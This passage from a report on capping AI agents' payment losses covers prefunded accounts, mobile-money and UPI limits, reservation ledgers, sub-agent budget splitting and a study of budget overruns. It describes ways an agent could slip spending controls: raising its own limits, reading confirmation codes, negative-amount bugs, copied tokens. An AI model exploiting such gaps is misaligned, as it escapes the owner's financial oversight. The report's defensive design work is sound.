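A self-held wallet still limits losses if the owner puts little into it. With $100 in the wallet, the café owner's AI agent cannot spend $5,000. But she does not fully control how much comes in. Base's *x402 payments* explains that developers can also use x402 to build AI agents that charge other agents for their services. If her agent earned $900 selling summaries of the coffee report, it could lose $1,000, even though she had sent it only $100. A mobile money account would refuse income that took it over its balance limit. A self-held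 wallet has no such limit unless someone writes one into its software or regularly moves the surplus out.

### Should an AI agent hold money at all?

Many companies would prefer that their AI agents not hold their own balances. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents "may not need money; they need permission to spend it". The company's treasury department, which manages its cash, can keep the money in one place and let software create only the payment obligations the company has approved. A control system checks the agent's identity, the limit, the recipient and the purpose. It then chooses between a virtual card, a bank transfer and stablecoins, though this choice matters less than the checks.

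Keeping the money in the company's bank account, rather than giving each agent its own balance, has practical advantages. A company that gave each of its 500 AI agents $100 would have $50,000 spread over 500 accounts, even if most of the agents bought nothing that week. If that money sat idle, the company would lose $2,000 a year in interest at 4%. Staff would have to reconcile all those accounts, and one agent could run out of money halfway through a job while another had plenty. Money in the company's bank account also keeps its deposit insurance and is not at risk if another provider fails.

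The permission limits losses only if the check works. The check can fail if someone sets it up wrongly, an attacker steals the credentials that control it, or a fault makes the software approve everything. The café owner's possible loss then depends on which account the agent draws on. She could lose $5,000 with a credit card, $3,000 plus any overdraft with a debit card, or $100 with a prefunded account or wallet that holds $100, provided nothing refills it.

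Researchers at the company T54 argue that safety training makes an AI agent's failures less likely but does not rule them out, which leaves a "guarantee gap" between how reliable the agent usually is and the firm assurance users want. They expect people to give AI agents only low-risk tasks unless there is a way to limit possible losses, as Fortune (2026) reported. If they are right, a separate balance could lead people to use AI agents more, since a principal who can lose no more than $100 has less reason to approve every purchase.

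A balance check is software, like a permission rule, and can also fail. But a provider uses the same balance check for every payment by every customer, so a fault in it is likely to show up quickly, and it would cost the provider money. A permission rule written for one café's shopping agent gets much less testing. With both a balance check and a permission rule in place, a large loss requires two separate failures.

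The separate balance is therefore worth its drawbacks for anyone who needs a firm maximum, and permission rules are still useful within it. The balance stops the café owner's AI agent from spending more than $100, while a mandate can stop it from spending that money on concert tickets. Permission rules alone make more sense for a company whose bank account is already small compared with the loss it could bear, or whose agents need large sums at unpredictable times. Such a company accepts a larger maximum loss in exchange for convenience, and should calculate how large that loss could be.

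### Which arrangements could carry a cap now

A mobile-money-style cap needs a separate balance with no credit behind it, a ceiling on that balance, a limit on how much can leave the account in a given period, and a firm that enforces these rules and keeps the money safe.

A prefunded account is the closest match to mobile money. The provider keeps the ledger, so it can refuse payments into or out of the account, as Safaricom does. The provider still has to offer limits on both the balance and spending, and the principal has to turn off any overdraft or automatic refill. How to design such an account, including when it may accept more money, is a separate problem.

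A card token works if it draws on a prepaid card. The café owner would load $100, and the token's limit would apply within that balance. The card networks would still be widely accepted, and in many cases she could dispute a purchase. On a credit card, the same token limits the flow of money but provides no separate balance.

A mandate has no balance to run out, so it cannot enforce a spending cap by itself. It works best as a set of instructions attached to a prefunded account, where the account provider keeps the running total.

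A custodian could enforce every part of the cap on a stablecoin wallet, since it has the key and can refuse to sign transactions. With a self-held wallet, prefunding works immediately, but code has to enforce the other limits. Klungness and colleagues note that developers can set spending limits and slow down payments directly in the software for some crypto transactions. Enforcing limits this way is harder when several AI agents share a wallet.

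American law may discourage companies from offering the strongest caps. Klungness and colleagues explain that a tool that only carries out payments the user has already authorised is less likely to need a money transmission licence, which American states require of firms that move other people's money. A platform may need one if it pools users' funds, shares control of their wallet keys, or can pause and redirect payments, even if it has these powers only to prevent fraud. To enforce a cap, a firm must be able to stop payments, so an operator that wants to avoid applying for licences across the United States has a reason to leave that power with someone else. The simplest solution is to use an account at a bank or payment firm that already has permission to hold customers' money.

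## Designing a prefunded, capped account for an AI agent

No regulator or company seems to have published a design that applies both mobile money's custody rules and its limits to an AI agent's account. The design below is therefore this report's own, based on mobile money law, Indian payment rules and recent technical papers.

Some published ideas resemble parts of this design. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* suggests that banks may create "agent-specific accounts or sub-wallets" apart from the user's main account, partly because fraud systems could then learn what is normal for the agent. The law firm Osborne Clarke uses the term "bounded delegation" for limits on how much an AI agent may pay, how often and to whom. Its *Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that the European Union has no special regime for such payments, so the ordinary rules on consent and authentication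 apply.

### India's limits on software that pays

India has come closest to limiting by rule what software can spend. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is an instant payment network that people use to pay from their bank accounts by phone. In October 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, allowed account holders to let a device or program pay from their account. According to *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a summary by the law firm Khaitan & Co, each device or program may spend up to 5,000 rupees (about $53) per payment and 15,000 a month, but no more than 5,000 in total during the first 24 hours. It may pay only merchants in India, not other people.

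The summary lists no daily limit after the first day, so a faulty program could spend its monthly allowance of 15,000 rupees in three payments. If the count restarts on the first of the month, the program could spend 30,000 rupees within minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. An account holder may also authorise up to five devices or programs, which raises the maximum monthly total to 75,000 rupees. The money comes from the holder's ordinary bank account, where only the limit check protects the rest of the balance.

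Another UPI feature, Reserve Pay, is more like prefunding. A customer blocks a sum in their bank account and lets a merchant or app draw on it in several payments. Many banks cap the block at 10,000 rupees and 90 days, according to PaymentsJournal.

NPCI has been preparing a fuller protocol for AI agents that may use both features. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, reported that groceries and other small, frequent purchases would probably come first, and that the Reserve Pay limits might change for AI agents. But NPCI put the protocol on hold in September 2026, the day before its planned launch. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), NPCI still needed the central bank's clearance and was working on user protection and on what happens when agents "go rogue".

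### Subscriber, custodian or cash agent?

The rules for three kinds of mobile money participant could apply to an AI agent: subscribers, custodians of other people's money, and cash agents.

If the AI agent's account follows the rules for mobile money subscribers, a person or company owns the account, and the agent can start payments from it but do nothing else. The provider limits how much money the account can hold and how much can move through it in a given period. If the agent keeps reordering the same groceries, the provider refuses the first order that would exceed the daily limit or the balance.

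The custodian's rules matter when an operator holds money for many principals. Suppose an operator collects $200 from each of 1,000 families, and its AI agent buys groceries for all of them from one pool of $200,000. The operator is in much the same position as a mobile money issuer, so it should keep the pool fully backed and separate from its own money, and not use it for its own purposes. These duties have to bind the operator rather than the agent, because software owns nothing and cannot cover a shortfall.

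Custody rules would catch an agent that spent more than a family's balance. Suppose one family has spent its $200 and the agent pays for a further order, worth $60, from the pool. The operator still owes the other 999 families $199,800 but holds only $199,740, and that night's reconciliation would show the gap. The rules would not catch an agent that wasted a family's own $200, since the books would still balance.

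In Tanzania, for example, the rules let a cash agent hold a large balance for a narrow purpose. A company could likewise give its AI agent a large balance that can pay only the company's regular suppliers. A thief who took over the agent could not send the money to their own account unless they could also add a payee to the list of suppliers. The agent could still order 1,000 brake pads instead of 100, but the company would know who had its money and could ask to return the goods.

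The subscriber's rules are the best starting point because only they, of the three, cap total spending regardless of what the agent buys. A list of permitted payees is a useful addition. If a licensed provider keeps each principal's balance in that principal's name, the operator never has to hold the money and can avoid most of the custodian's duties.

### Carrying the rules over

Most of mobile money's rules have a direct equivalent:

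| Mobile money rule | Equivalent for an AI agent's account |
|---|---|
| A trust always holds at least what the issuer owes customers | A licensed provider holds the money and records each principal's balance |
| The issuer may not spend or lend the float | Neither the provider nor the operator may use the balance for itself |
| The issuer creates e-money only after it receives money | The provider adds a top-up only after the money arrives, and gives no overdraft |
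| Balance limit | The same, based on what the principal can afford to lose between reviews |
| Limits per payment and per day | The same, with a limit on the number of payments |
| Monthly load limit | A limit on total top-ups |
| Cash agents may not make personal transfers | The account can pay only named payees |
| The payer receives a record of each payment | The provider sends the record to a person as well as to the AI agent |

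The last rule comes from Kenya's 2014 Regulations. As printed in the Kenya Gazette, they require the payer's provider to send a reference, the payee's details, the amount and the date "without undue delay". The principal needs this notice because an AI agent could receive it and do nothing, and the loss from a fault depends on how soon somebody spots it.

Mobile money is no guide to who should control the limits. A subscriber owns the money, decides when to add more and makes the payments herself, so regulators had no reason to separate these powers. An AI agent spends someone else's money, so the owner has to decide which powers to withhold from it.

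### Setting up the account

Suppose a family in Denver wants an AI agent to buy its groceries, which cost about $140 a week.

The family starts by moving money into an account that only the agent uses. Setting a $200 budget in the agent's software would not have the same effect. *TrustBound* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents' payments, points out that an allowance is "a cap, not a money transfer". If the budget software failed, the agent could reach the rest of the family's money.

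The family then rules out credit by turning off any overdraft and checking that the provider never pays a shop first and collects the money later. It also has to check for credit outside the account. If the family's usual supermarket login has a saved credit card, the agent could use that card, so the agent needs its own login with no other way to pay.

The family then limits the account to a balance of $200, payments of up to $150, total spending of $150 a day, and two payments a day. A limit on each payment does little by itself, because software can pay so often. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), a paper on AI agents as market participants, gives 100 requests a minute as a typical technical limit on payment systems. At that rate, an agent limited to $150 per payment could make 144,000 payments a day and spend up to $21.6 million.

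Many small losses can add up in the same way when an agent trades. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a method for checking AI agents' blockchain transactions, lets an agent lose a small share of each trade, plus a small fixed amount, to fees and price movements, but counts every loss against a session budget. With a limit of 1% plus $1 per trade, an agent could lose $6 on a $500 trade and $600 on 100 such trades, but a $50 session budget would stop it after eight.

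The provider has to apply the limits to the price the seller will charge. In *TrustBound*, the payment service reads the amount from the seller's authenticated checkout and ignores any figure supplied alongside it. If someone presents a $200 checkout with a separate note that the price is $1, the service rejects the payment.

Some prices are not final at checkout. A grocery order that includes meat sold by weight might come to $148 at checkout and $153 once packed. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, describes software that reserves the maximum possible cost before each purchase of AI computing and refuses the purchase if that amount doesn't fit in the budget. For groceries, the provider would reserve the shop's stated maximum and release any unspent money after the final charge. This works only if the shop cannot charge more than the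 maximum.

The family also needs a top-up rule. Every Sunday evening, one parent reads the list of the week's payments and then brings the balance back up to $200. A parent who adds money before reading the list may be paying for another week of the same fault.

The family lists who the account can pay, here two supermarkets and a pharmacy. *Proof-Gated Signing* gives each approved payee its own cap, so the family could allow $150 at a supermarket but only $30 at the pharmacy. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, also lets the principal require human review of the first payment an agent makes under a new policy. The family would then see whether the agent had understood its instructions before it followed them every week.

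Finally, the family keeps control of the settings. The agent must not be able to raise a limit, add a payee, start a top-up or approve its own requests. It also should not be able to read phone messages or emails containing the provider's confirmation codes, since it could use a code to change the settings. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. Davidovic and Tourpe similarly recommend that the AI agent propose payments and a separate system with fixed rules accept or reject them.

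A bug in the budget software can give the agent this control. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for AI agents, lets one agent give part of its budget to another and subtracts that part from its own. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could "give" another agent minus $50 and end up with $150. The developers fixed this in the next version, and *TrustBound* also rejects negative amounts.

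Overlapping rules can have the same effect. Under *AESP*, a payment goes through if any one of an agent's policies allows it. If the family had a policy of $150 a day for groceries and another of $1,000 for emergencies, the agent could use the emergency policy to buy groceries unless that policy prevented it. The account's limits should therefore apply to all payments together, whichever policy permits them.

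### The most the account can lose

The limits give a maximum loss for any period, such as the time between the start of a fault and the moment someone freezes the account:

*Loss ≤ the smallest of B + T, n × D, and k × P*

Here *B* is the balance at the start, *T* is the total topped up during the period, *D* is the daily limit, *n* is the number of full or partial calendar days in the period, *P* is the limit per payment, and *k* is the number of payments the agent can make. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the payments buy nothing of value and nobody refunds them.

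Each of the three amounts is a maximum in its own right:

- An account without credit can pay out only what was in it at the start and what came in later, so the loss cannot exceed *B + T*.
- The agent can spend at most *D* on each calendar day, so it can spend at most *n × D* over *n* days.
- If it makes no more than *k* payments of no more than *P*, it spends at most *k × P*.

All three hold at once, so the loss cannot exceed the smallest. Calendar days matter because the agent can spend its daily limit twice in one night if the count resets at midnight. If the provider instead uses a rolling 24-hour count, as *AESP* does, *n* is the length of the period in days, rounded up.

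Any money that enters the account counts towards *T*, including payments from other people or agents.

The formula depends on three conditions. The account must not offer credit, because otherwise the balance can fall below zero and *B + T* is no longer a maximum. The agent must have no other account, because the limits apply only to this one. The agent must also be unable to commit the family to pay more than the balance.

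The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the agent pays a $50 deposit for a holiday cottage and accepts terms that charge $800 for cancelling. The account has lost only $50, but the family may owe another $750 if it cancels. A meal kit subscription at $60 a week with a 12-week minimum could cost $720, although the first payment looks like an ordinary grocery order. The family can reduce this risk by allowing only purchases that the agent pays for in full at checkout, and by choosing payees that don't sell subscriptions.

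Blockchain wallets have a similar problem, because an owner can give another party permission to withdraw coins later, up to a stated amount. *Proof-Gated Signing* describes a system that rejects any set of transactions that would leave such a permission with a party the owner has not approved.

### A household's groceries

Suppose the Denver family's agent malfunctions on Sunday evening, just after a parent has topped the account up to $200, and starts ordering groceries as often as it can.

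If a parent sees the first receipt and freezes the account before midnight, the family loses at most $150, the daily limit. If nobody looks until the following Sunday evening, the fault spans eight calendar days. The daily limit would allow $1,200 of spending over that time, but the account runs out after $200.

Suppose the parents replace the Sunday routine with automatic top-up. Whenever the balance falls to $50 or less, the provider refills it to $200 from their main bank account. If the agent orders $150 of groceries, the balance drops to $50 and the provider adds $150. Without a daily limit, the agent could do this ten times in an afternoon and spend $1,500, although the account would never hold more than $200. With the daily limit, it can place only one such order a day and spend $1,200 by the following Sunday.

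| When the family stops the fault | B + T | n × D | k × P | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | $200 | $150 | $300 | $150 |
| The next Sunday, with top-ups by hand | $200 | $1,200 | $2,400 | $200 |
| The next Sunday, with automatic top-up | No fixed maximum | $1,200 | $2,400 | $1,200 |

India's UPI Lite, which offers automatic refills on a large scale, is a small balance that people use for everyday payments without entering a PIN. Its original limits were 200 rupees per payment, 2,000 in the wallet and 4,000 a day, according to NPCI's *Product Booklet*. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, later raised the payment limit to 1,000 rupees and the wallet limit to 5,000, according to its *Amendment to Framework for Facilitating Small Value Digital Payments in Offline Mode*.

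Users can now set their UPI Lite wallet to refill automatically. Apps must stop after five automatic refills a day, according to Lexplosion's *NPCI introduces feature of auto top up in UPI Lite*, and each refill can be up to 5,000 rupees, according to Republic World's *UPI Lite now supports higher limits, automatic wallet top-up*. Someone who starts the day with a full wallet could therefore spend 30,000 rupees, six times the balance limit, unless a separate daily limit stops them. After the fifth refill, they have to add money by hand and may then notice that something is wrong.

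Automatic top-up is acceptable if the total is fixed in advance. If the family allowed one automatic refill of $100 a week, *B + T* would be $300 and the maximum loss would rise from $200 to $300. Kenya's monthly load limit similarly caps the total that can be added. A refill that depends only on a low balance has no such limit, and a faulty agent can trigger it by spending.

For some tasks, limiting the number of payments can cap an agent's losses. If the family had another agent that bought a weekly train ticket, the provider could allow it one payment of up to $40 a week. The agent could then lose at most $40 a week, even if its account held $200, provided the payment count did not reset during the week.

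### A company's spare parts

A bus company uses an AI agent to order spare parts for its repair depot. The agent spends about $6,000 a week with 12 suppliers. The company caps the account balance at $8,000, daily spending at $2,000, each payment at $1,000 and the number of payments at ten a day. Every Monday at noon, the finance manager checks the past week's orders against the parts that arrived, then refills the account to $8,000.

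Suppose the agent starts ordering useless parts just after a refill, and a mechanic notices on Wednesday at noon. The fault has spanned three calendar days, so the agent could have spent $6,000. If the provider counts spending over the previous 24 hours rather than per calendar day, the maximum is $4,000. This change keeps the same limits and doesn't restrict the agent's normal work.

If the mechanic says nothing, the finance manager should find the problem at the next Monday's check. By then, the company could have lost the full $8,000. If the manager is busy and refills the account without checking, the agent could spend another $8,000 within a week.

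| When the company stops the fault | B + T | n × D, by calendar day | k × P | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | $8,000 | $6,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| The next Monday | $8,000 | $16,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| The Monday after, with an unchecked refill | $16,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 | $16,000 |

The balance limit caps the loss between checks, but only if somebody checks the payments before each refill. A provider could help by showing the manager the week's payments and asking for a decision on any unusual ones before accepting the refill.

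Now suppose the company has ten depots and opens an identical account for each. Ten agents that use the same model and instructions may all make the same mistake on the same day. The company could then lose up to $60,000 by Wednesday and $80,000 by the next Monday. Each account would still be within its limits, so no provider would refuse a payment.

The company could keep the total at $8,000 by dividing it among the depots, as *Concordat* does when one agent hands part of its budget to another. But each depot would get only $800, which would last less than a day at $6,000 a week. A single limit shared by all ten accounts would be more practical, provided it still works when several agents pay at once.

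### Does a low cap make the agent useless?

People use AI agents to avoid handling every purchase themselves, and a low cap brings some of that work back. *Beyond the Sum* argues that payment systems already prevent AI agents from working independently at machine speed. It points to identity checks that need a person, limits on how often software can send requests, and settlement that takes one or two days for cards and three to five for international transfers. A cap with regular reviews seems to add another obstacle.

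However, a cap need not slow the agent down between reviews. The depot's agent can pay a supplier in a fraction of a second as long as there is money in the account. A lower cap does take more staff time, because the account has to be refilled more often. The number of refills a month is at least the agent's monthly spending divided by the balance limit. At about $24,000 a month, the depot needs at least three refills with a limit of $8,000, or 30 with a limit of $800. If each check takes 15 minutes, staff spend at least 45 minutes a month on checks with the higher limit, or seven and a half hours with the lower one.

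The company can therefore choose the cap by weighing the extra staff time against how much less it could lose. Lowering the cap from $8,000 to $4,000 would take staff another 45 minutes a month. That is probably worthwhile if an $8,000 loss would hurt the business, but not if the company would barely notice it.

For an agent that makes very small payments, the company should drop the limit on the number of payments and rely on the daily total and the balance. If the agent buys data at a tenth of a cent per request, a maximum of ten payments a day would make it useless, while a daily limit of $5 would allow 5,000 requests.

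#### Approval for large payments

Large purchases are a bigger problem, because some legitimate orders will exceed any sensible cap. The usual solution is to have a person approve payments above a threshold. Suppose the depot's agent placed 200 orders last quarter, of which 180 cost up to $500, 16 cost between $500 and $1,000, and four cost more. The manager would have approved four orders that quarter with a threshold of $1,000, or 20 with a threshold of $500.

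The lower threshold would catch more of the expensive mistakes but would not change the maximum loss in any of the depot's three cases. At $500 per payment and ten payments a day, the agent could still reach its $2,000 daily limit with four orders. To reduce the worst case, the company has to lower the daily limit, lower the balance limit or notice faults sooner.

An approval should cover only one purchase. If the depot needs a $5,000 engine, the manager can approve that engine, from that supplier, at that price, and the provider can reserve an extra $5,000 for the payment. Raising the agent's general limits for the day would be quicker, but would let the agent spend the $5,000 on anything its suppliers sell. The approval threshold should also apply to the day's total with each supplier, or the agent could split an $1,800 order into two of $900 and need no approval.

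In *Concordat*, the AI model can request an action that needs approval, but only an approver chosen by the application can approve or reject it. The approver also needs to see the seller's description of the order, because an agent that misunderstood an instruction may also misdescribe what it is buying.

Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-value or high-risk payments but do not think it is sufficient. People may be unable to react when time is short or many failures happen at once, and waiting for approval can disrupt a company's cash management. This is a good reason to require few approvals and back them with a firm cap. If the manager is asleep or approves too readily, the agent still can't spend more than the account allows without a specific top-up.

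#### Higher limits for a good record

A principal can also start an agent with low limits and raise them as it proves reliable. India's limit of 5,000 rupees in the first 24 hours is a simple version, though it depends on time rather than on how well the software behaves. Ant's Agent Trust Rating controls how much autonomy an AI agent gets, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*. Gong proposes using audit records similarly to update an agent's future limits and the parties it may deal with.

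Unlike Tanzania's identity-based tiers, the depot's would depend on the agent's record. They might look like this:

| Tier | Balance limit | Daily limit | What the agent needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $500 | A person has reviewed its first order |
| 2 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 100 orders without a serious mistake |
| 3 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 300 orders without a serious mistake |

A clean record is limited evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that has made 100 payments without a serious mistake could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean payments, that upper limit falls to about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, an agent that places 200 orders a quarter would average two serious mistakes a quarter.

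Even these figures are reliable only if future payments resemble past ones. A company can learn little about how the agent will choose a gearbox from a hundred orders for cheap light bulbs. If the operator replaces the underlying model, the agent is in effect new and has no record, so it should return to the first tier or at least repeat some of the tests. An attacker could also wait until the agent has earned its highest limits before trying to take it over.

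The provider can safely lower a limit automatically when something goes wrong, because the worst result is a delayed order. A person should approve every increase, as *AESP* requires for any change that gives an agent more power. The highest tier should still depend on how much the company can afford to lose between checks. If that is $8,000, the top limit should stay at $8,000 even after 10,000 perfect orders.

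## Making one cap hold across sub-agents and simultaneous payments

The bus company could give its ten depots one shared limit instead of ten separate ones, but a shared limit can fail when two AI agents use it at the same moment. Suppose one depot's AI agent hands part of its work to two other AI agents, called sub-agents. They may spend at most $100 between them. One tries to buy brake pads for $80, and the other tries to buy filters for $80.

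| Step | What happens | Budget shown as left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first sub-agent reads the budget | $100 |
| 2 | The second sub-agent reads the budget | $100 |
| 3 | The first approves its $80 payment | $100 |
| 4 | The second approves its $80 payment | $100 |
| 5 | The software records the first payment | $20 |
| 6 | The software records the second payment | −$60 |

Both sub-agents checked the budget and obeyed it, yet the company has spent $160. Programmers call this a race condition. If the sub-agents pay from a prefunded account that holds only $100, the provider should refuse the second payment. But if the $100 is just a figure in the company's software and the account holds $8,000, both payments will go through.

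*Token Budgets* reproduces the fault with three sub-agents that each make one call to an AI model. Their shared cap is 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call costs 23 units. The software checks the cap before each call but records the cost only after the model replies, so all three sub-agents can pass the check before any cost is recorded. In all 30 trials, the three calls went ahead and cost 69 units in total. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the fault works but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. With a cap of 100 units, the same code stayed within its budget, so a developer could miss the fault until somebody lowers the cap or adds more sub-agents.

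### Reserve, pay, then settle

The remedy is to set the money aside before paying, with no gap between checking the budget and reducing it:

1. A sub-agent asks to spend up to a stated maximum.
2. The budget software checks that the amount is available and reserves it, in one operation that no other request can interrupt.
3. The sub-agent pays.
4. The software records the actual price as spent and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget. If the payment definitely failed, it returns the whole amount.

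If the brake pads turn out to cost $76, the budget changes like this:

| | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| The first sub-agent reserves $80 | $20 | $80 | $0 |
| The second asks for $80 and the software refuses | $20 | $80 | $0 |
| The first payment settles at $76 | $24 | $0 | $76 |

Let *L* be the limit, *S* the amount spent and *R* the total of all open reservations. The software accepts a request for an amount *x* only if *S + R + x ≤ L*. Accepting it raises *R* by *x*, so *S + R* cannot exceed *L*. Settling the payment moves at most *x* from *R* to *S*, and cancelling it only lowers *R*. The amount spent therefore never exceeds the limit, whatever order the requests arrive in. This holds only if no seller charges more than the reserved maximum and every payment goes through the same software.

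In the *Token Budgets* experiment, a lock that made the sub-agents take turns at the second step kept them within the cap in all 30 trials. However, the software reserved 31 units for each call to be safe, so only one call fitted within the 60 units and the other two were refused, even though two calls would have used only 46. A refused sub-agent has to wait until the first call settles, which leaves 37 units free, before it can try again.

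The hardest decision is when to release a reservation. *AESP* counts the money as spent as soon as its software returns a signed payment, and releases the reservation only if signing fails. The AI agent could send a signed payment at any time, so releasing the reservation after signing would let the agent use the same part of the budget twice.

A dropped connection causes a similar problem. If the brake pad seller's server stops responding just after the sub-agent pays, nobody knows whether the payment went through. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an unknown outcome and requires the software to look up the payment by its reference before anyone tries again. If the $80 also stays reserved until the outcome is known, the second sub-agent may have to wait to buy its filters, but the company can't end up paying $160.

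*Provable Authority* describes a payment control system from ChainIT, whose executives wrote the paper. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent has $5,000 left of its monthly allowance when two $4,000 proposals arrive at once. A reservation ledger processes them one at a time, so the first succeeds and the second fails because only $1,000 is left. The system then issues a single-use authorisation for the exact payment that succeeded, valid for seconds or minutes.

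If a person has to approve a payment, the ledger reserves the money before the approval request is sent, so no other agent can spend it while the person decides. An unanswered request keeps that money unavailable, so these reservations need a deadline. The paper presents a design and reports no tests of it.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An AI agent can hand over part of its budget along with part of its work. Suppose an agent with $100 creates two sub-agents. If it splits the budget, giving each of them $40 and keeping $20, the total is still $100. If it copies the budget, so that each sub-agent may also spend up to $100, the three can spend $300 between them. Each further level of copying raises the total. If an agent creates three sub-agents and each of those creates three more, the 13 agents can spend $1,300.

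Forbidding a sub-agent from having a higher limit than its parent does not solve this, because several copies can each obey the rule and still exceed the cap together. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system with this kind of rule, the Agent Identity Protocol, which gives each AI agent a signed token stating what it may do and the most it may spend. In one example, the first token allows $5.00. Its holder gives a research agent a token for $0.50, and the research agent gives a temporary sub-agent a token for $0.10. Each token can only narrow the permissions in the one before it, and the software rejected all 100 attempts to widen them.

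However, each budget is a ceiling for one token, not a running balance. The research agent could issue 20 valid tokens with a $0.10 ceiling each, which would let its sub-agents spend $2.00 in total, four times its own ceiling. Whoever checks a token confirms that its budget isn't negative but does not add up past spending. Prakash leaves the total to the runtime, the software that runs the agents. Sub-agents can report their costs when they finish, but reporting is optional, and by default nobody else verifies the reports.

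This approach is fast because anyone can verify a token in less than a millisecond without contacting the agent that issued it. Enforcing a running total, however, requires checking a shared record before every payment. Signed tokens therefore work well for fixed permissions, such as which tools an agent may use, but capping total spending requires a separate ledger.

*Concordat* splits the budget between a parent agent and its sub-agents, and it does not let a sub-agent have an unlimited budget if its parent has a limit. An early bug that let agents give away negative amounts shows why preserving the total is not enough. When a parent with $100 gave a sub-agent minus $50, the two budgets still added up to $100, but the parent could spend $150. The version that fixed this bug also fixed one that let agents keep running after they used up their dollar budget.

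*Concordat* automatically counts how much text the model processes and how many tools it uses, but the developer's program has to report dollar amounts. If that program fails to report an $80 purchase, the budget still shows the $80 as available.

*AESP* combines splitting with a running total. It takes a sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and also debits the parent for every payment the sub-agent makes. Together, an agent and all the sub-agents below it therefore can't spend more than that agent's limit. The debit should come out of the money set aside for the sub-agent, since taking it from the rest of the parent's budget would count the payment twice.

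A person must also sign the policy for each new sub-agent, so an agent can't multiply its spending power by creating more of them. These protections work only if agents have to go through the policy software to sign a payment, because an agent that can reach the signing function directly can ignore every limit.

The running total also has to include what the parent spent before it delegated. Suppose an agent has spent $70 of its $100 and creates a sub-agent with a limit of $60. The new limit is lower than the parent's, but only $30 is left. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that the damage an agent could do cannot grow as authority passes down a chain of agents, provided each one inherits the amount its parent has already used. The paper's budgets cover potential damage and computing costs, but the same condition applies to purchases. The proof covers a single chain, so two sub-agents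 with the same parent could still each spend the last $30 unless both draw on the same counter.

### Budget overruns in real projects

*Token Budgets* also has evidence of how spending controls fail in practice. Its author searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for building AI agents, using terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidate reports, the author kept 110, dating from 2023 to April 2026. In 63, a user described an actual overrun. In most of the other 47, developers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or faulty, or users asked for one. A second person classified the reports independently and largely agreed with the author.

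The collection can't show how common overruns are, because the author chose projects partly for their budget problems and the search left out closed commercial products. In a separate check of 20 popular projects, selected without budget-related search terms, 12 had similar reports.

Among all 110 reports, the most common cause was a retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failing step and pays each time. The main causes were:

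| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats a failing step | 27 |
| The software tracks costs poorly | 22 |
| An agent keeps adding to the text the model has to process | 13 |
| The software has no working overall budget | 12 |
| Several sub-agents spend at once | 11 |

The remaining 25 involved growing storage, ignored settings, and images or other media. These categories are rough, since the two people who sorted the reports agreed only moderately on the causes.

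The largest reported loss was about $2,150, and another user spent $235 in four days. Developers sometimes fixed a fault within a day or two of the first report, but the author found no case where anyone stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it.

Most of these costs were for running AI models, not for buying goods. Model calls are harder to reserve for because their cost depends on how much the model writes. With the paper's standard estimates, reservations averaged about six times the actual cost. A shop usually states its price before the agent pays, so an agent buying brake pads at a fixed price can reserve the exact amount. But retry loops and simultaneous spending could affect purchases in the same way as model calls, and a repeated purchase can easily cost more than a repeated model call.

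#### A budget that the programming language protects

The paper's remedy is a "typed" budget written in the programming language Rust. The compiler, which turns code into runnable software, rejects code that copies the budget, spends the same money twice or keeps using a budget after handing it to a sub-agent. It would reject the faulty code in the experiment with three sub-agents before that code could run. The cap itself still depends on reserving a high estimate of the cost before each model call.

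The author tested the typed budget against five common controls, with a cap of two cents. Each control overspent in all 30 runs, because some counted steps instead of money and others checked the cost only after the call. The typed budget never overspent. In a trial inside a working Rust framework, four sub-agents shared a budget of five cents and spent four cents in total.

However, an ordinary four-line counter using the same estimates did equally well with one agent, and properly locked counters did equally well with several. The typed budget's cap is no stricter, but certain programming mistakes become impossible to overlook, which is useful for new software written in Rust. The 21 projects in the study use other languages, mostly Python, so their developers would have to rely on locks and careful testing.

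The typed budget also leaves several problems unsolved:

- It relies on the AI company to report the cost of each call correctly. In a simulation where the reports showed only a fifth of the true cost, all 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. In a similar run, reconciling with the true bill after every three calls reduced this to 593 sessions and cut the worst overrun from 171% to 53%.
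- Some models charge for hidden reasoning, which can be five to 50 times as long as the visible answer and which the usual limit on output does not cover.
- The budget exists inside one running program. If a company runs copies of the program on two servers, each has its own budget.
- Any code with permission to create a budget can create another one.

Large companies routinely run copies of a program on several servers, so a cap on purchases needs to be somewhere that every copy has to use, most obviously the account the payments come from.

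### Where a blockchain wallet can enforce a limit

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey payments between AI agents on blockchains and describe three places where code can enforce a limit:

- A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, can control access to the money and let an agent take only certain actions.
- The owner can give an agent an allowance of a particular coin. The coin's own contract then refuses any transfer above that amount.
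- A programmable wallet can check each payment against its own rules before the payment goes ahead. These rules can take past payments into account, so they can limit total spending or the rate of payments.

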